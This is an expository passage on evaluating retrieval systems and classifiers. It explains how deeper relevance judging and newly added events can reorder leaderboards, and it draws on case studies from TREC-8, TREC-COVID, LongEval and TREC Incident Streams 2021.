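Runs 2 and 3 lose recall and nDCG because the assessor now knows of four relevant tweets instead of three, and neither run returned the fourth, D. Run 3 had perfect recall before only because no one had read D.

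Run 1 also has to be measured against four tweets, but the credit for D outweighs this. In general, suppose a run had found *t* of *R* known relevant items, and further judging turns up *m* more, of which the run had returned *a*. Then

$$\frac{t+a}{R+m}>\frac{t}{R}\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\frac{a}{m}>\frac{t}{R}$$

A run's recall therefore rises only if it returned a larger share of the new relevant items than of the old ones. When the new items are scattered over many runs, most runs return a smaller share of them, so their recall falls.

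Average precision behaves similarly. A real example is the re-judging of TREC-8, a news search collection from 1999. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) pooled five new runs, three of them neural, with 52 of the old runs that had not contributed to the pool in 1999. Assessors read 3,842 new documents and found 158 relevant ones. Two of the neural runs, monoBERT and TCT-ColBERT, had each retrieved 23 of these, more than any other run. Even so, monoBERT's mean average precision (MAP) fell from 0.2728 to 0.2721, and TCT-ColBERT's fell from 0.2209 to 0.2198. The best run's MAP fell from 0.4692 to 0.4587.

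Third, the judged set comes to include items the systems were less sure about. This matters most for classifiers that organisers score only on judged items, as in Incident Streams, where Buntain and colleagues deepened the judging in 2021. In an invented example, a shallow pool contains 50 urgent tweets, and a classifier marks 45 of them as urgent, along with 10 that are not. Deeper judging adds 30 urgent tweets that are harder to recognise, of which the classifier catches 12, and exposes 18 more false alarms. Its recall falls from 45/50 = 0.90 to 57/80 = 0.71 and its precision from 45/55 = 0.82 to 57/85 = 0.67.

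So deeper judging can lower a classifier's precision but not a search run's precision at *k*. The earlier score of 0.82 was correct for the tweets it covered, but most of those were easy.

### Which scores keep their order

If assessors have already judged every item that the runs returned in their top *k*, any further judgments cover items that no run returned there. So precision at *k* and DCG, the discounted gain before division by the best possible value, stay the same.

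Recall changes, but only through its divisor, which all runs share. If the number of known relevant items for event *e* grows from $R_e$ to $R'_e$, every run's recall on that event is multiplied by

$$c_e=\frac{R_e}{R'_e}$$

For nDCG, the factor is the old best possible DCG divided by the new one. Average precision works like recall if it is also computed only over the fully judged part of the list. Nelson and colleagues use this argument to show that new judgments cannot change the order of runs within a single query. For example, if run A had twice the recall of run B on an event before the new judgments, it still does afterwards.

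The macro-average has no such guarantee, because each event has its own factor. The difference between the average scores of runs A and B becomes

$$\bar{s}'_A-\bar{s}'_B=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}c_e\,(s_{A,e}-s_{B,e})$$

where *m* is the number of events. An event whose count of known relevant items grows a lot gets a small factor, so it contributes less to the difference than before.

For example, suppose two events have 10 known positives each. System A finds 8 in the first event and 3 in the second, while system B finds 4 and 6. Assessors then discover 10 more positives in the first event that neither system returned.

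| | Recall, event 1 | Recall, event 2 | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B, before | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A, after | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| B, after | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

System A still finds twice as many positives as B in the first event, but its lead there has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.20. It still trails by 0.30 in the second event, so B now has the higher mean. Four new positives in the first event would have been enough to reverse the order. If the assessors had instead found 10 more in each event, both means would have halved and A would have stayed ahead. The ranking changes only when the new positives are spread unevenly over events.

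In real collections, further judging adds relevant documents unevenly across topics. Over two extensions of the judgments for the first round of TREC-COVID, the number of known relevant documents grew from 72 to 80 for one topic and from 74 to 167 for another. If all the documents a run returned had been judged at the start, its recall would fall to 90 percent of its old value on the first topic and to 44 percent on the second.

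F1 needs more care. With *t* correct items among the *n* that a system returned or labelled, and *R* known positives, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2t}{n+R}$$

With a fixed cutoff, *n* is the same for every run and the order within an event stays the same. But classifiers can mark different numbers of tweets, so their order can change even within a single event. A classifier that marks few tweets has an advantage while few positives are known. Suppose classifier A marks 5 tweets, all correctly, and classifier B marks 20, of which 9 are correct. With 10 known positives, A scores 10/15 = 0.67 and B scores 18/30 = 0.60. If assessors find 20 more positives that neither had marked, A drops to 10/35 = 0.29 and B to 18/50 = 0.36.

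These reversals require either that the systems' scores are fairly close or that the counts shift a lot. Nelson and colleagues simulated 500 orders of adding systems to a pool and found reversals only between nearly tied systems. In a harsher test on TREC-8, Voorhees and colleagues removed the relevant documents that only runs with human involvement had contributed, then merged in the new pools, which recovered fewer than 100 of the 1,131 lost documents. This left about a fifth of the known relevant documents missing, yet the MAP ranking of 134 runs kept a tau of 0.982 with the original. The automatic runs had not retrieved most of the lost documents in their top 100, so mainly the divisor in their scores changed. The runs with human involvement had led by enough to stay ahead without the relevant documents that only they had found.

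### Rescoring the first round of TREC-COVID

Unusually, TREC-COVID's organisers kept judging documents for the same topics after the first leaderboard was out. For the first round, in April 2020, 56 teams submitted 143 runs on 30 topics. Assessors had about a week, so the organisers asked each team to rank its runs by priority and pooled only the top seven documents of each team's first choice. They added judgments of the top 40 documents from each of three runs of their own, which they had pooled before the deadline. This gave 8,691 judgments, or about 290 per topic.

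The runs overlapped less than usual. The depth-7 pools from the 56 pooled runs held almost 7,000 documents, compared with the 11,760 they would have held if no two runs had shared a document. In *TREC-COVID*, Voorhees, Alam and colleagues (2020) warned that comparisons between runs were "likely unstable for many measures".

Voorhees tested this in two NIST notes by rescoring the same 143 runs. *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1* (Voorhees, 2020) added 5,770 judgments on documents at ranks 8 to 14 of the same 56 runs. A month later, *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools for TREC-COVID Round 1* (Voorhees, 2020) added about 4,500 more, on documents that second-round runs had ranked in their top seven. Many second-round systems had used the published judgments to look for similar documents, so Voorhees expected some of the documents they found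 to differ in content from those found earlier. Only 1,926 of the judgments added in the second note concerned papers that were already in the first-round collection and could affect the scores.

| Measure | Tau, ranks 8–14 added | Tau, second-round documents also added | Largest move by one run, after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 33 places |
| nDCG at 10 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 21 places |
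| bpref | 0.964 | 0.955 | 15 places |
| MAP | 0.964 | 0.951 | 19 places |

Both columns of tau compare the new ranking with the original. After the first extension, Voorhees found no individual runs with large changes in rank, which she called "heartening". Large changes appeared only after she added documents from other runs. Reading further down the same lists had missed many of the documents in those runs.

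Of the original judged documents, 27 percent were at least partly relevant. The share fell to 18.5 percent at ranks 8 to 14, as expected further down a ranked list. It rose to 24 percent among the usable second-round documents, because these came from the top of new lists. In all, the number of known relevant documents grew by 65 percent, from 2,352 to 3,876.

This growth barely affected two of the four measures. Precision at 5 doesn't use the total number of relevant documents. nDCG at 10 uses only the best ten, and 28 of the 30 topics already had at least ten fully relevant documents, so their best possible score could not rise. The best possible score rose for only one topic after both extensions. Changes in these two measures therefore come almost entirely from credit for documents that had been unjudged. MAP depends on the total, and Voorhees notes that average precision from shallow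 pools tends to be too high.

### The run that rose 33 places

The run that moved most was RMITBFuseM2, from RMIT University in Melbourne. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper (2020) explain in *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* how they built it. Benham wrote ten queries for each topic and ran them through eight ranking models, with and without automatic query expansion. The team then merged the 160 lists into one. For "coronavirus response to weather changes", the queries included "coronavirus humidity" and "coronavirus winter temperatures viable". This variety let the run find papers that a single query would have missed.

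RMIT submitted a second run, RMITBM1, which moved recent papers up the merged list. The team made this run its first priority, so the organisers pooled it and left RMITBFuseM2 out. Favouring recent papers hurt the results, so of these two runs, only the weaker one had all its top-ranked papers judged.

By precision at 5, RMITBFuseM2 was originally in about 59th place. The added judgments moved it up 33 places, and by nDCG at 10 it rose 21. Benham and colleagues also rescored the first round with the judgments from all later rounds, using rank-biased precision with *p* = 0.5. Their run rose 35 places. Three other runs also moved far more than the rest:

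| Run | Rank | Score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMITBFuseM2 | 65 → 30 | 0.586 → 0.674 | 0.246 → 0.045 |
| PS-r1-bm25none | 60 → 38 | 0.592 → 0.641 | 0.205 → 0.108 |
| sab20.1.blind | 74 → 55 | 0.547 → 0.615 | 0.267 → 0.110 |
| BM25R2 | 91 → 73 | 0.468 → 0.557 | 0.366 → 0.098 |

RMITBFuseM2's score was clearly uncertain after the first round. With *p* = 0.5, its residual, the possible gain from unjudged documents, was 0.246, so its true score could lie anywhere between 0.586 and 0.832. At the same *p*, a run with judgments for its top seven documents has a residual of at most 0.008.

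In the original scoring, 78 percent of the judged weight in RMITBFuseM2 was on relevant documents (0.586 out of 0.754). Of the weight that later judgments covered, 44 percent was on relevant documents (0.088 out of 0.201). The rule of ignoring unjudged documents would therefore have given too high a score, because a smaller share of their weight was on relevant documents, and the rule of counting them all as wrong gave too low a score, because some were relevant.

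The first-round scores made the team's methods look average at best, and the team could not tell whether query expansion was helping. So for the second round it switched expansion off, made some other changes and finished slightly below average. Benham and colleagues write that they might have kept query expansion if they had known how well RMITBFuseM2 really did. They recommend holding fewer rounds with more judgments in each, and publishing residuals next to scores.

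### Why the overall ranking looked stable

A tau of 0.945 over 143 runs means that about 280 of the 10,153 pairs of runs changed order, ignoring ties. Each changed pair involves two runs, so the average run changed order with about four others, while RMITBFuseM2 changed order with at least 33.

Some of this stability was guaranteed in advance. Assessors had judged the top five documents of all 56 pooled runs, so these runs' precision at 5 was final. That fixed the order of 1,540 pairs, or 15 percent of the total, whatever the new judgments were. The other 87 runs' scores could only rise or stay the same, so a pooled run could lose places only if an unpooled run overtook it. High tau is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the first-round judgments were fair to unpooled runs.

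Many of the remaining pairs were unlikely to change because one run was much better than the other. Voorhees reports that runs near the bottom that had very little in common with the others stayed there after the first extension, since judging more of their documents did not uncover many more relevant ones. The runs that moved were mostly unpooled runs that had already done fairly well. In the crowded middle of the table, a small gain is enough to pass many other runs.

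Precision at 5 makes such jumps in rank easier. Over 30 topics it depends on only 150 documents per run, so the mean scores of the 143 runs could take only 151 different values. Five more relevant documents in a run's top 5 lists add 0.033 to its mean. MAP uses far more of each list, so one more relevant document at rank 4 changes it much less. RMITBFuseM2 rose only 7 places by MAP.

The run's bpref rank did not change. Bpref skips unjudged documents, and it had ranked the run about 19th from the start. But an early bpref rank does not reliably predict ranks by other measures. BM25R2 was about 26th by bpref and 91st by rank-biased precision, and the complete judgments raised it only to 73rd by rank-biased precision. The two measures differ because rank-biased precision with *p* = 0.5 depends mostly on the first few documents.

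Overall, the deeper measures had only a slight advantage. MAP had nearly the same tau as precision at 5, although its largest single change in rank was 19 places, compared with 33 for precision at 5. Voorhees concludes only that the judgments seem "equally as reusable" for both kinds of measure. Her explanation is that although measures that go further down the list include many more unjudged documents, each of those documents has less influence on the score.

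In TREC-8, re-judging changed the ranking of runs less under precision at 10 (tau = 0.9991) than under MAP (tau = 0.9933). The original pools included the top 100 documents from 71 runs, so the original judging had missed hardly any relevant documents in the top ten of any run. A measure's stability depends on where the unjudged documents are in the lists, as well as on how many documents the measure covers.

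A change in rank should be read together with the change in score. In the TREC-8 study, the monoBERT run rose 53 places on one topic when its average precision went from 0.0022 to 0.0188. That rise means very little, because most automatic runs had done very badly on the topic. RMITBFuseM2's gain of 0.088 in rank-biased precision was much more substantial.

A team can count the unjudged documents in its own runs without waiting for more judgments. Voorhees says a comparison is stable for most measures if both runs have similar numbers of unjudged documents, especially if the numbers are small. If one run has many more, she recommends using a measure that is robust to missing judgments or requiring a larger difference in scores before calling one run better.

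### When more than a third of the judged items are relevant

To tell whether a pool is too shallow before organisers pay for a deeper one, NIST looks at the share of judged documents that are relevant. If the share is above one third for a topic, past experience suggests that many more relevant documents remain unjudged, because the assessors were still finding them at a high rate when they stopped. A lower share does not prove that the assessors had found nearly all the relevant documents.

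*On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) reports such a case. In the 2017 news collection that TREC built with a bandit method, 21 of the 50 topics were above one third. Many of the known relevant documents each appeared in only one team's runs, and Voorhees judged the collection less reusable than its makers had wanted.

In the first round of TREC-COVID, the share was above one third for 8 of the 30 topics. All eight were still above it after the first extension, and seven were after the second, when one fell to 32.5 percent. For one of the eight, the share rose from 50.8 to 51.7 percent as the number of judged documents grew from 321 to 594.

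NIST's counts make it possible to check how well the sign worked:

| | The 8 topics above one third | The other 22 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Known relevant documents at first | 1,063 | 1,289 |
| After both extensions | 1,729 | 2,147 |
| New relevant documents per topic | 83 | 39 |
| Growth | 63% | 67% |
| Share of new judgments that were relevant | 35% | 15% |

The sign correctly picked out the topics with the most relevant documents still to find, about twice as many per topic as the others. It did not pick out the topics where the known relevant set would grow fastest in proportion, and that proportional growth determines how far recall falls. On a topic about ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, only 27 percent of the judged documents were relevant at first, but the number of relevant documents then rose from 66 to 135. The topic whose relevant set grew most, from 74 to 167,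 had started at 25 percent.

TREC-8 assessors, by contrast, originally judged 86,830 documents for 50 topics, ten times as many documents as in the first round of TREC-COVID. Only 5 percent of them were relevant, as were 4 percent of the documents added to the judged set more than twenty years later.

Some collections contain more relevant documents than assessors can judge on any realistic budget. The organisers of the 2021 deep learning track at TREC made the passage collection almost 16 times larger and the document collection nearly four times larger. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, report that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample of the relevant documents for most topics. Measures that depend on the total number of relevant documents were unreliable even for the runs that had contributed to the pool. Precision near the top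 of the list was no substitute, because runs could easily get the maximum score on many topics. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the organisers changed the next year's task to reduce the number of relevant results per query, so that the same judging effort would go further.

TREC-COVID gained many more judgments over its later rounds. In *On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, Voorhees and Roberts (2021) found the final collection comparable to earlier TREC search collections, and existing tests revealed no apparent problems. The collection still violated some older rules of thumb for quality, and they note that there is no definitive way to establish how good it is.

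## What new events do to the ranking

New events can reorder a leaderboard even when every judgment is complete and correct. A macro-average over seven disasters is a sample mean that estimates how well a system handles disasters in general. Seven other disasters would have given a different average, and sometimes a different winner.

### Which variation reorders systems

The score of system *j* on event *e* can be split into parts:

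$$y_{ej}=\mu+\tau_e+\alpha_j+(\tau\alpha)_{ej}+\varepsilon_{ej}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_e$ is how easy the event is for all systems, and $\alpha_j$ is how good the system is across events. The interaction $(\tau\alpha)_{ej}$ is how much better or worse the system does on this event than those three terms predict. The last term is noise, such as an assessor's mistakes.

Subtracting system B's score from system A's on the same event removes $\mu$ and $\tau_e$:

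$$d_e=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+\left[(\tau\alpha)_{eA}-(\tau\alpha)_{eB}\right]+(\varepsilon_{eA}-\varepsilon_{eB})$$

A hard new event therefore lowers everyone's average without changing the order. The first bracket is the same on every event, so only the interaction and the noise can make one set of events rank A and B differently from another. An invented example:

| | Flood | Wildfire | Earthquake | Mean of first two | Mean of all three |
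|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Both systems score 0.20 lower on the wildfire than on the flood, so the wildfire doesn't change their ranking. The earthquake reverses the ranking because A does poorly on earthquakes and B doesn't.

Differences in difficulty are usually large. *Enhancing access to the Bibliome*, an account of TREC's 2004 genomics search task, reports average precision over 47 runs of 0.307 for the first topic and 0.058 for the second. The interaction, or how well a system suits a particular event, is harder to measure, because researchers cannot separate it from noise with only one score per system and event. They need repeated scores, which they get by using several assessors or by splitting the documents at random and scoring each part. *Improving the Accuracy of System Performance Estimation by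 Using Shards* (Ferro and Sanderson, 2019) reviews this work. In a study by Bodoff and Li with several assessors, the interaction was smaller than the differences between topics but larger than the differences between systems.

### How large the sampling error is

If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-event differences $d_e$ and *m* is the number of events, the standard error of the difference between two systems' averages is

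$$SE=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With an illustrative $s_d$ of 0.10, the standard error is 0.038 for 7 events and 0.020 for 26. If A is truly better by 0.02, B will still score higher in about 30 percent of samples of 7 events and 15 percent of samples of 26, assuming roughly normal errors. An observed gap would have to exceed about 0.092 with 7 events, or 0.040 with 26, to pass a two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level. A gap of 0.02 would not reach two standard errors until there were 100 events.

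A growing benchmark keeps its old events, which steadies the ranking somewhat. Suppose system A leads system B by an average of 0.02 after 7 events, and the organisers add 19 more. B overtakes A only if it beats A by more than 0.0074 on average over the new events. The chance of that is about 37 percent if the two systems are really equally good, and 12 percent if A's true advantage is 0.02.

The standard deviation has to be calculated from the differences between the two systems being compared. Two versions of the same classifier may score high and low on the same events, so that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.02 across events. A gap of 0.02 over 7 events would then be 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Error bars drawn separately around each system's average don't show this, because they include differences in difficulty between events,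 which cancel out in the comparison.

Judging more tweets from the same seven disasters reduces the noise within each event but does not change the interaction. Even with perfect labels for every tweet, the test set would still cover only seven disasters. *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* describes a statistical method for estimating a test's reliability from the numbers of queries and assessors before anyone builds the collection.

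### Which events, and how many positives they have

The formula assumes that the events are independent draws from the disasters that users care about. Organisers seldom have such a sample. For instance, they learn less from several tornadoes in one outbreak than from the same number of unrelated disasters.

The mix of disasters matters too. Suppose A is better by 0.06 on wildfires and worse by 0.04 on floods. If a share *w* of the events are wildfires and the rest are floods, A's expected lead is

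$$0.06w-0.04(1-w)=0.10w-0.04$$

A leads by 0.031 when five of the seven events are wildfires, but trails by 0.009 when eight of 26 are. Collecting more events in the same proportions would make the second result more precise, but not more relevant to an agency that deals mainly with wildfires.

Other features of an event can have the same effect. A classifier trained on English tweets may lose its advantage when the new disasters happen in Spanish-speaking countries. A system that always raises 100 alerts may do well on a large flood with 80 urgent tweets and badly on a small one with five. A system that is good at finding rescue requests gets little credit for it on events with hardly any.

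Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*, explain that TREC-COVID's organisers added five topics in each round after the first, to fill gaps in the existing set and to cover questions that had recently become prominent. The organisers also balanced the topics across laboratory science, clinical medicine and public health. These choices made the test more useful during the pandemic, but the later topics were not a random sample from the same population as the first 30.

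Macro-averaging also gives small events a lot of influence. If an event has only two urgent tweets, finding one more of them raises a system's recall on that event by 0.50 and its average recall over 7 events by 0.071. In an event with 200 urgent tweets, finding one more raises the average by 0.0007. A single tweet in the small event can therefore outweigh a 0.02 difference in average recall from the other six events combined.

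Search researchers have long known about this problem. Ferro and Sanderson cite Voorhees's warning that average precision is unstable for topics with fewer than about five relevant documents. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026), which proposes a new ranking measure, tested 66 pairs of systems on random samples of 25 to 2,000 queries. The tests detected differences more reliably on queries with more reference answers. With many topics, however, the damage to the whole ranking may be limited. Ferro and Sanderson describe a study by Yang and colleagues in which allowing for the uncertainty of each topic's score hardly changed the overall rankings, though it left fewer significant differences. With seven events, one erratic score affects the average much more, so the ranking is worth recalculating with each event left out in turn.

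### Splitting the topics in two

Researchers can measure sampling error directly by randomly splitting a benchmark's topics into two sets and ranking the same runs on each. The swap rate is the share of pairs of runs whose order reverses between the two sets.

Zobel's 1998 study included an early version of this test. He split the topics of a TREC-5 search task into two halves and compared about 4,500 pairs of runs. He found only 7 cases in which a run was significantly better on one half but no better on the other. This is limited evidence that leaderboard rankings are stable, because he counted only contradictions of significant results, and a leaderboard also ranks runs whose differences are not significant.

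Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, calculated how often a second set of topics of the same size would lead to a different conclusion, given the number of topics and the observed gap in scores. Using several TREC collections, they dropped the weakest quarter of the runs and randomly split the topics into two sets fifty times. Because both sets had to come from the same collection, they could measure error rates directly only for sets of up to 25 topics, and they extrapolated for larger sets. The error rates were higher than they had expected.

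Sanderson and Zobel published further error curves in 2005. They also warned that the method might inflate the swap rate when each set contains half of the topics, because choosing one set then determines the other.

Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, had a larger collection to work with, TREC's 2004 Robust track, with 249 topics and 110 runs. They split the topics 1,000 times at each size and scored the runs by nDCG. The table shows the swap rates for all runs and for those of one participating team, FUB:

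| Topics in each set | All runs | FUB's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| 25 | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 15.0% |
| 125 | 6.1% | 9.1% |

Ignoring ties, a swap rate of 25.1 percent corresponds to a tau of 0.50, and a rate of 13.3 percent to a tau of 0.73. Swap rates may well be higher near the top of a leaderboard than across all runs, because the full set includes many easy comparisons between good and bad systems.

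The team's runs swapped more often, presumably because many had similar scores. Voorhees and Buckley had reported the opposite for runs from a single team. Ferro and Sanderson suspect the earlier result came from dropping weak runs in one comparison but not the other, and from combining score gaps across collections. In their own results for a 2018 collection, however, the runs from RMIT swapped slightly less often than the whole field.

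They tested Sanderson and Zobel's concern by also drawing topics with replacement, so that a topic could appear more than once. This made almost no difference in the large collection, where the swap rate at 125 topics was 6.1 percent either way, and they conclude that the concern was unfounded. But in two collections of 50 topics, split into halves of 25, the rates were 9.9 and 12.2 percent without replacement and 8.9 and 10.5 percent with it. Drawing without replacement may therefore slightly inflate the swap rate when the whole collection is small.

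Significance tests do not remove the problem. Ferro and Sanderson estimated the probability that a significant result on one set would not reappear on the other, including cases where the second set showed no significant difference. With 25 topics and a correction for multiple comparisons, this probability was 18 percent for all runs and 93 percent for FUB's runs.

*A few good topics* traces how widely recommendations for the number of topics have varied. In 1976, Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 requests of little use and 250 usually acceptable. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees recommended at least 25 and preferably 50, and a 2008 study by Webber and colleagues arrived at 150. A benchmark with 7 or even 26 disasters is small by most of these standards.

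By comparison, when Nelson and colleagues enlarged the pool for a fixed set of queries, the only systems that swapped places had final scores within 0.001 of each other. When the judgments already cover the systems' top results, new topics are much more likely to change the ranking than new judgments are. New judgments can matter more for a run with many unjudged items, like the one that rose 33 places in TREC-COVID.

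### The same questions in different collections

A new disaster also brings a new set of irrelevant tweets, which alone can affect the ranking. In *Size and Source Matter*, Jones, Turpin and colleagues (2014) isolated this effect in five TREC news and document collections. They divided the non-relevant documents by source, such as the *Financial Times* or the *Los Angeles Times*, and added all the relevant documents to each part. They then compared 16 ranking models on every part, using the same topics.

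The researchers calculated how often two parts agreed on which of two models was significantly better, as a share of all the significant differences found in either part. They then averaged each part's agreement with the other parts and the whole collection. These averages ranged from 8 to 74 percent, with a median of 62. Much of the disagreement could come from differences that were significant in only one of the two parts, so these figures do not measure how often two models switched order. Still, the average values of tau were low, between about 0 and 0.67.

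Differences in size explained some of the disagreement. Parts made of randomly chosen documents agreed less when one was several times larger than the other, but they still generally agreed more than parts divided by source. This suggests that a system could rank differently on tweets from two floods, even if the calls for help were equally recognisable in both, if one stream also contained far more jokes, prayers or news reports.

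### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

LongEval, an evaluation at the European conference CLEF, tests search systems on successive snapshots of a changing collection. Its judgments come from users' clicks, not from a pool. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, compared rankings by nDCG@10:

| Task | Snapshots compared | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | March and May 2023 | 0.930 |
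| Web search | March and August 2023 | 0.893 |
| Scientific search | Late 2024 and January 2025 | 0.500 |

In web search, most scores had fallen well below their March level by August, but the ranking changed little. The model predicts this pattern when new queries are harder for every system. The lead still changed. A run from team RACOON was ahead of one from team RISE by 0.546 to 0.487 in March, but behind it by 0.368 to 0.381 in August.

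The scientific task had far fewer queries, 99 in the first snapshot and 492 in the second. Two runs tied for first place at the start with 0.161. In January they scored 0.220 and 0.216, while the new leader scored 0.292. Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the change, because two sets of 100 topics in Ferro and Sanderson's experiment gave a swap rate of 6.8 percent, or a tau of about 0.86. The documents also changed between the LongEval snapshots, and click data are sparse, with about 11 judgments per query in the training set. When Cancellieri and colleagues rescaled the scores for each query based on how all the systems did on that query, tau rose to 0.587.

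High agreement between old and new items can also be misleading. BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn questions into database queries, has a development set and a hidden test set. *SALUS* (2026), a study of labelling errors in such benchmarks, reports a tau of 0.664 between the two sets' rankings of the top 30 systems. It calculates that tau would be only about 0.41 if the hidden set were a clean, independent reference, and suggests that both sets contain the same kinds of labelling error. New events labelled under the same flawed guidelines could confirm an old ranking for the same reason.

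*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 image generators over 250 rounds of fresh prompts. Two models make images for the same 15 prompts, automated judges compare them, and the result updates each model's rating. The method uses no pool, so missing judgments on old items did not cause the ranking changes. The leaderboard subtracts three times the uncertainty from each model's rating so that a few lucky wins do not put a new model on top. After 250 rounds, the models ranked fourth and fifth for following the prompt were still only 9 points apart, with an uncertainty of about 35 points on each rating.

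### Separating new events from deeper judging

When organisers deepen the judging and add events together, three scorings of the same runs can separate the two effects. The numbers here are invented:

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 old events, old judgments | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| 7 old events, all judgments | 0.44 | 0.43 | +0.01 |
| All 26 events, all judgments | 0.41 | 0.43 | −0.02 |

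A's lead fell by 0.05 in total. Deeper judging accounts for 0.02 of the drop, since the events are the same in the first and second rows. The new events account for the other 0.03, since they are the only change between the second and third rows. On the 19 new events alone, B was better by about 0.031.

The runs' output, the scoring program and the rule for unjudged items must stay the same. The split can also depend on the order of the steps, because deeper judging affects the new events too. If the organisers recorded which run contributed each item and at what rank, they can cut the new events' pools back to the old depth, add those events first and then deepen all the judging. If the two orders give very different answers, it is better to report both.

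TREC-COVID shows why the second step is often impossible. Voorhees could rescore the first-round runs with more judgments, but those runs contain no results for the 20 topics added later. Getting those results would require running the original systems again, unchanged. Comparing the published leaderboards is no substitute, because the runs differ between rounds. Roberts and colleagues report 143 runs in the first round, 72 in the fourth and 126 in the fifth.

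Random subsets can show whether the effect of new events is unusually large. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, ranks models on random samples of a test set and compares each ranking with the one from the full set. For a benchmark that grew from 7 events to 26, one can repeatedly draw 7 of the 26 at random, rank the runs on each draw using all the judgments, and calculate tau with the full ranking. If the tau for the original seven events is typical of these draws, chance in the choice of events is enough to explain the change. If almost every random draw agrees better with the full ranking than the original seven do, the new events probably differ from the old ones in some way that affects the systems' performance, such as language or type of disaster.

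## TREC Incident Streams 2021: a benchmark extended in mid-year

Unlike TREC-COVID's organisers, the organisers of TREC Incident Streams (TREC-IS) could score early runs on events they added to the benchmark later. In March 2021 they released about 1.5 million tweets from 47 events and asked every team to label all the tweets, without saying which events the assessors would judge. They therefore already had the runs' output for the events they added later in the year.

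TREC-IS ended in 2021. Its home page lists seven editions since 2018 and links to a successor, CrisisFACTS. Buntain and colleagues count 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 events over the four years, almost half of them from 2021.

### What the systems had to do

Systems had to give each tweet a priority and one or more of 25 information types. *Transformer-based Methods with #Entities for Detecting Emergency Events on Social Media*, by Boros, Nguyen and colleagues, shows a tweet from after the 2020 Beirut explosion that asks people to give blood at Lebanese hospitals. The tweet has high priority and four types (donations, location, contextual information and sentiment). The organisers called six of the 25 types "actionable": requests for goods or services, requests for search and rescue, calls to evacuate, emerging threats, new sub-events and available services.

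Priority was a number from 0 to 1. The organisers cut the scale at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to get four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

McCreadie, Buntain and Soboroff (2021), in *TREC 2021-A Incident Streams Track Guidelines*, asked for two sets of 25 values per tweet, one with the system's confidence in each type and the other with a yes-or-no label for each type. The organisers used the confidence values to build the pool and the yes-or-no labels to score the run. This let each team choose its own threshold for turning confidence into a label.

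The organisers scored each run on eight measures. One was nDCG over the 100 tweets in each event to which the run gave the highest priority. Three covered information types: accuracy over all types, F1 over all types and F1 over the actionable ones. The other four covered priority, with F1 for the four levels and the Pearson correlation between the system's priority and the assessor's, each for all types and for actionable types. (Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation.)

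The organisers give conflicting accounts of how they averaged F1. According to the guidelines, they micro-averaged across events, but Buntain and colleagues say they macro-averaged. Under micro-averaging, events with more judged tweets count for more, so deeper judging of some events would also have increased their weight in the average.

### From the pool to the assessors

At depth 10, a run's 26 rankings (one for each type and one for priority) could contribute up to 260 tweets per event to the pool. NIST's *Runs* lists 14 runs submitted for the first edition of the year, so each event's pool could have held up to 3,640 tweets. The pools held about 1,500 to 2,300 because the rankings overlapped.

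The organisers then ranked the pooled tweets, putting first those that several systems had given high priority or to which a system had assigned a type with high confidence. They planned up to eight blocks of 500 tweets per event and, where possible, gave all of an event's blocks to one assessor, who started with the top block. Tweets within each block were in chronological order.

Assessors labelled an average of 2,555 tweets per event that year, just over five blocks, so a nominal depth of 20 did not guarantee that an assessor read every run's top 20 for every type. If time ran out, assessors left the tweets at the bottom of the order unread, such as unusual ones that only one system had picked with moderate confidence.

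Wang and Lillis (2021), who took part for University College Dublin, describe "pooling by priority" in *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track*, with each event's tweets sorted by priority score. According to the guidelines and the organisers' final paper, type confidence also decided which tweets went into the pool. The difference matters for anyone who reuses the labels, because a pool drawn by priority alone would be full of urgent tweets and have few examples of low-priority types, such as expressions of sympathy.

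### The extension

| Stage | Events | Pool depth | Timing in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-A | 7 | 10 | Runs due 3 May, scores due back 1 June |
| Public leaderboard | 7 others | 10 | Between the two editions |
| 2021-B | 26 (the same 14, judged further, and 12 new ones) | 20 for most events | Runs accepted until 18 October |

The leaderboard needed its own seven events because the organisers had returned the 2021-A judgments to the teams, who could have trained on them. When they announced 2021-B, the organisers said they would reuse the spring event data, judge some events for the first time and judge others in more depth. This let them evaluate any system submitted during the year. For the official results, they used each team's best system.

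Buntain and colleagues say they kept the events to track systems' progress over the year on the same data and to see how deeper judging affected the rankings. But the set of events also grew from 7 to 26 between 2021-A and 2021-B, so comparing the two sets of official scores can't isolate the effect of deeper judging.

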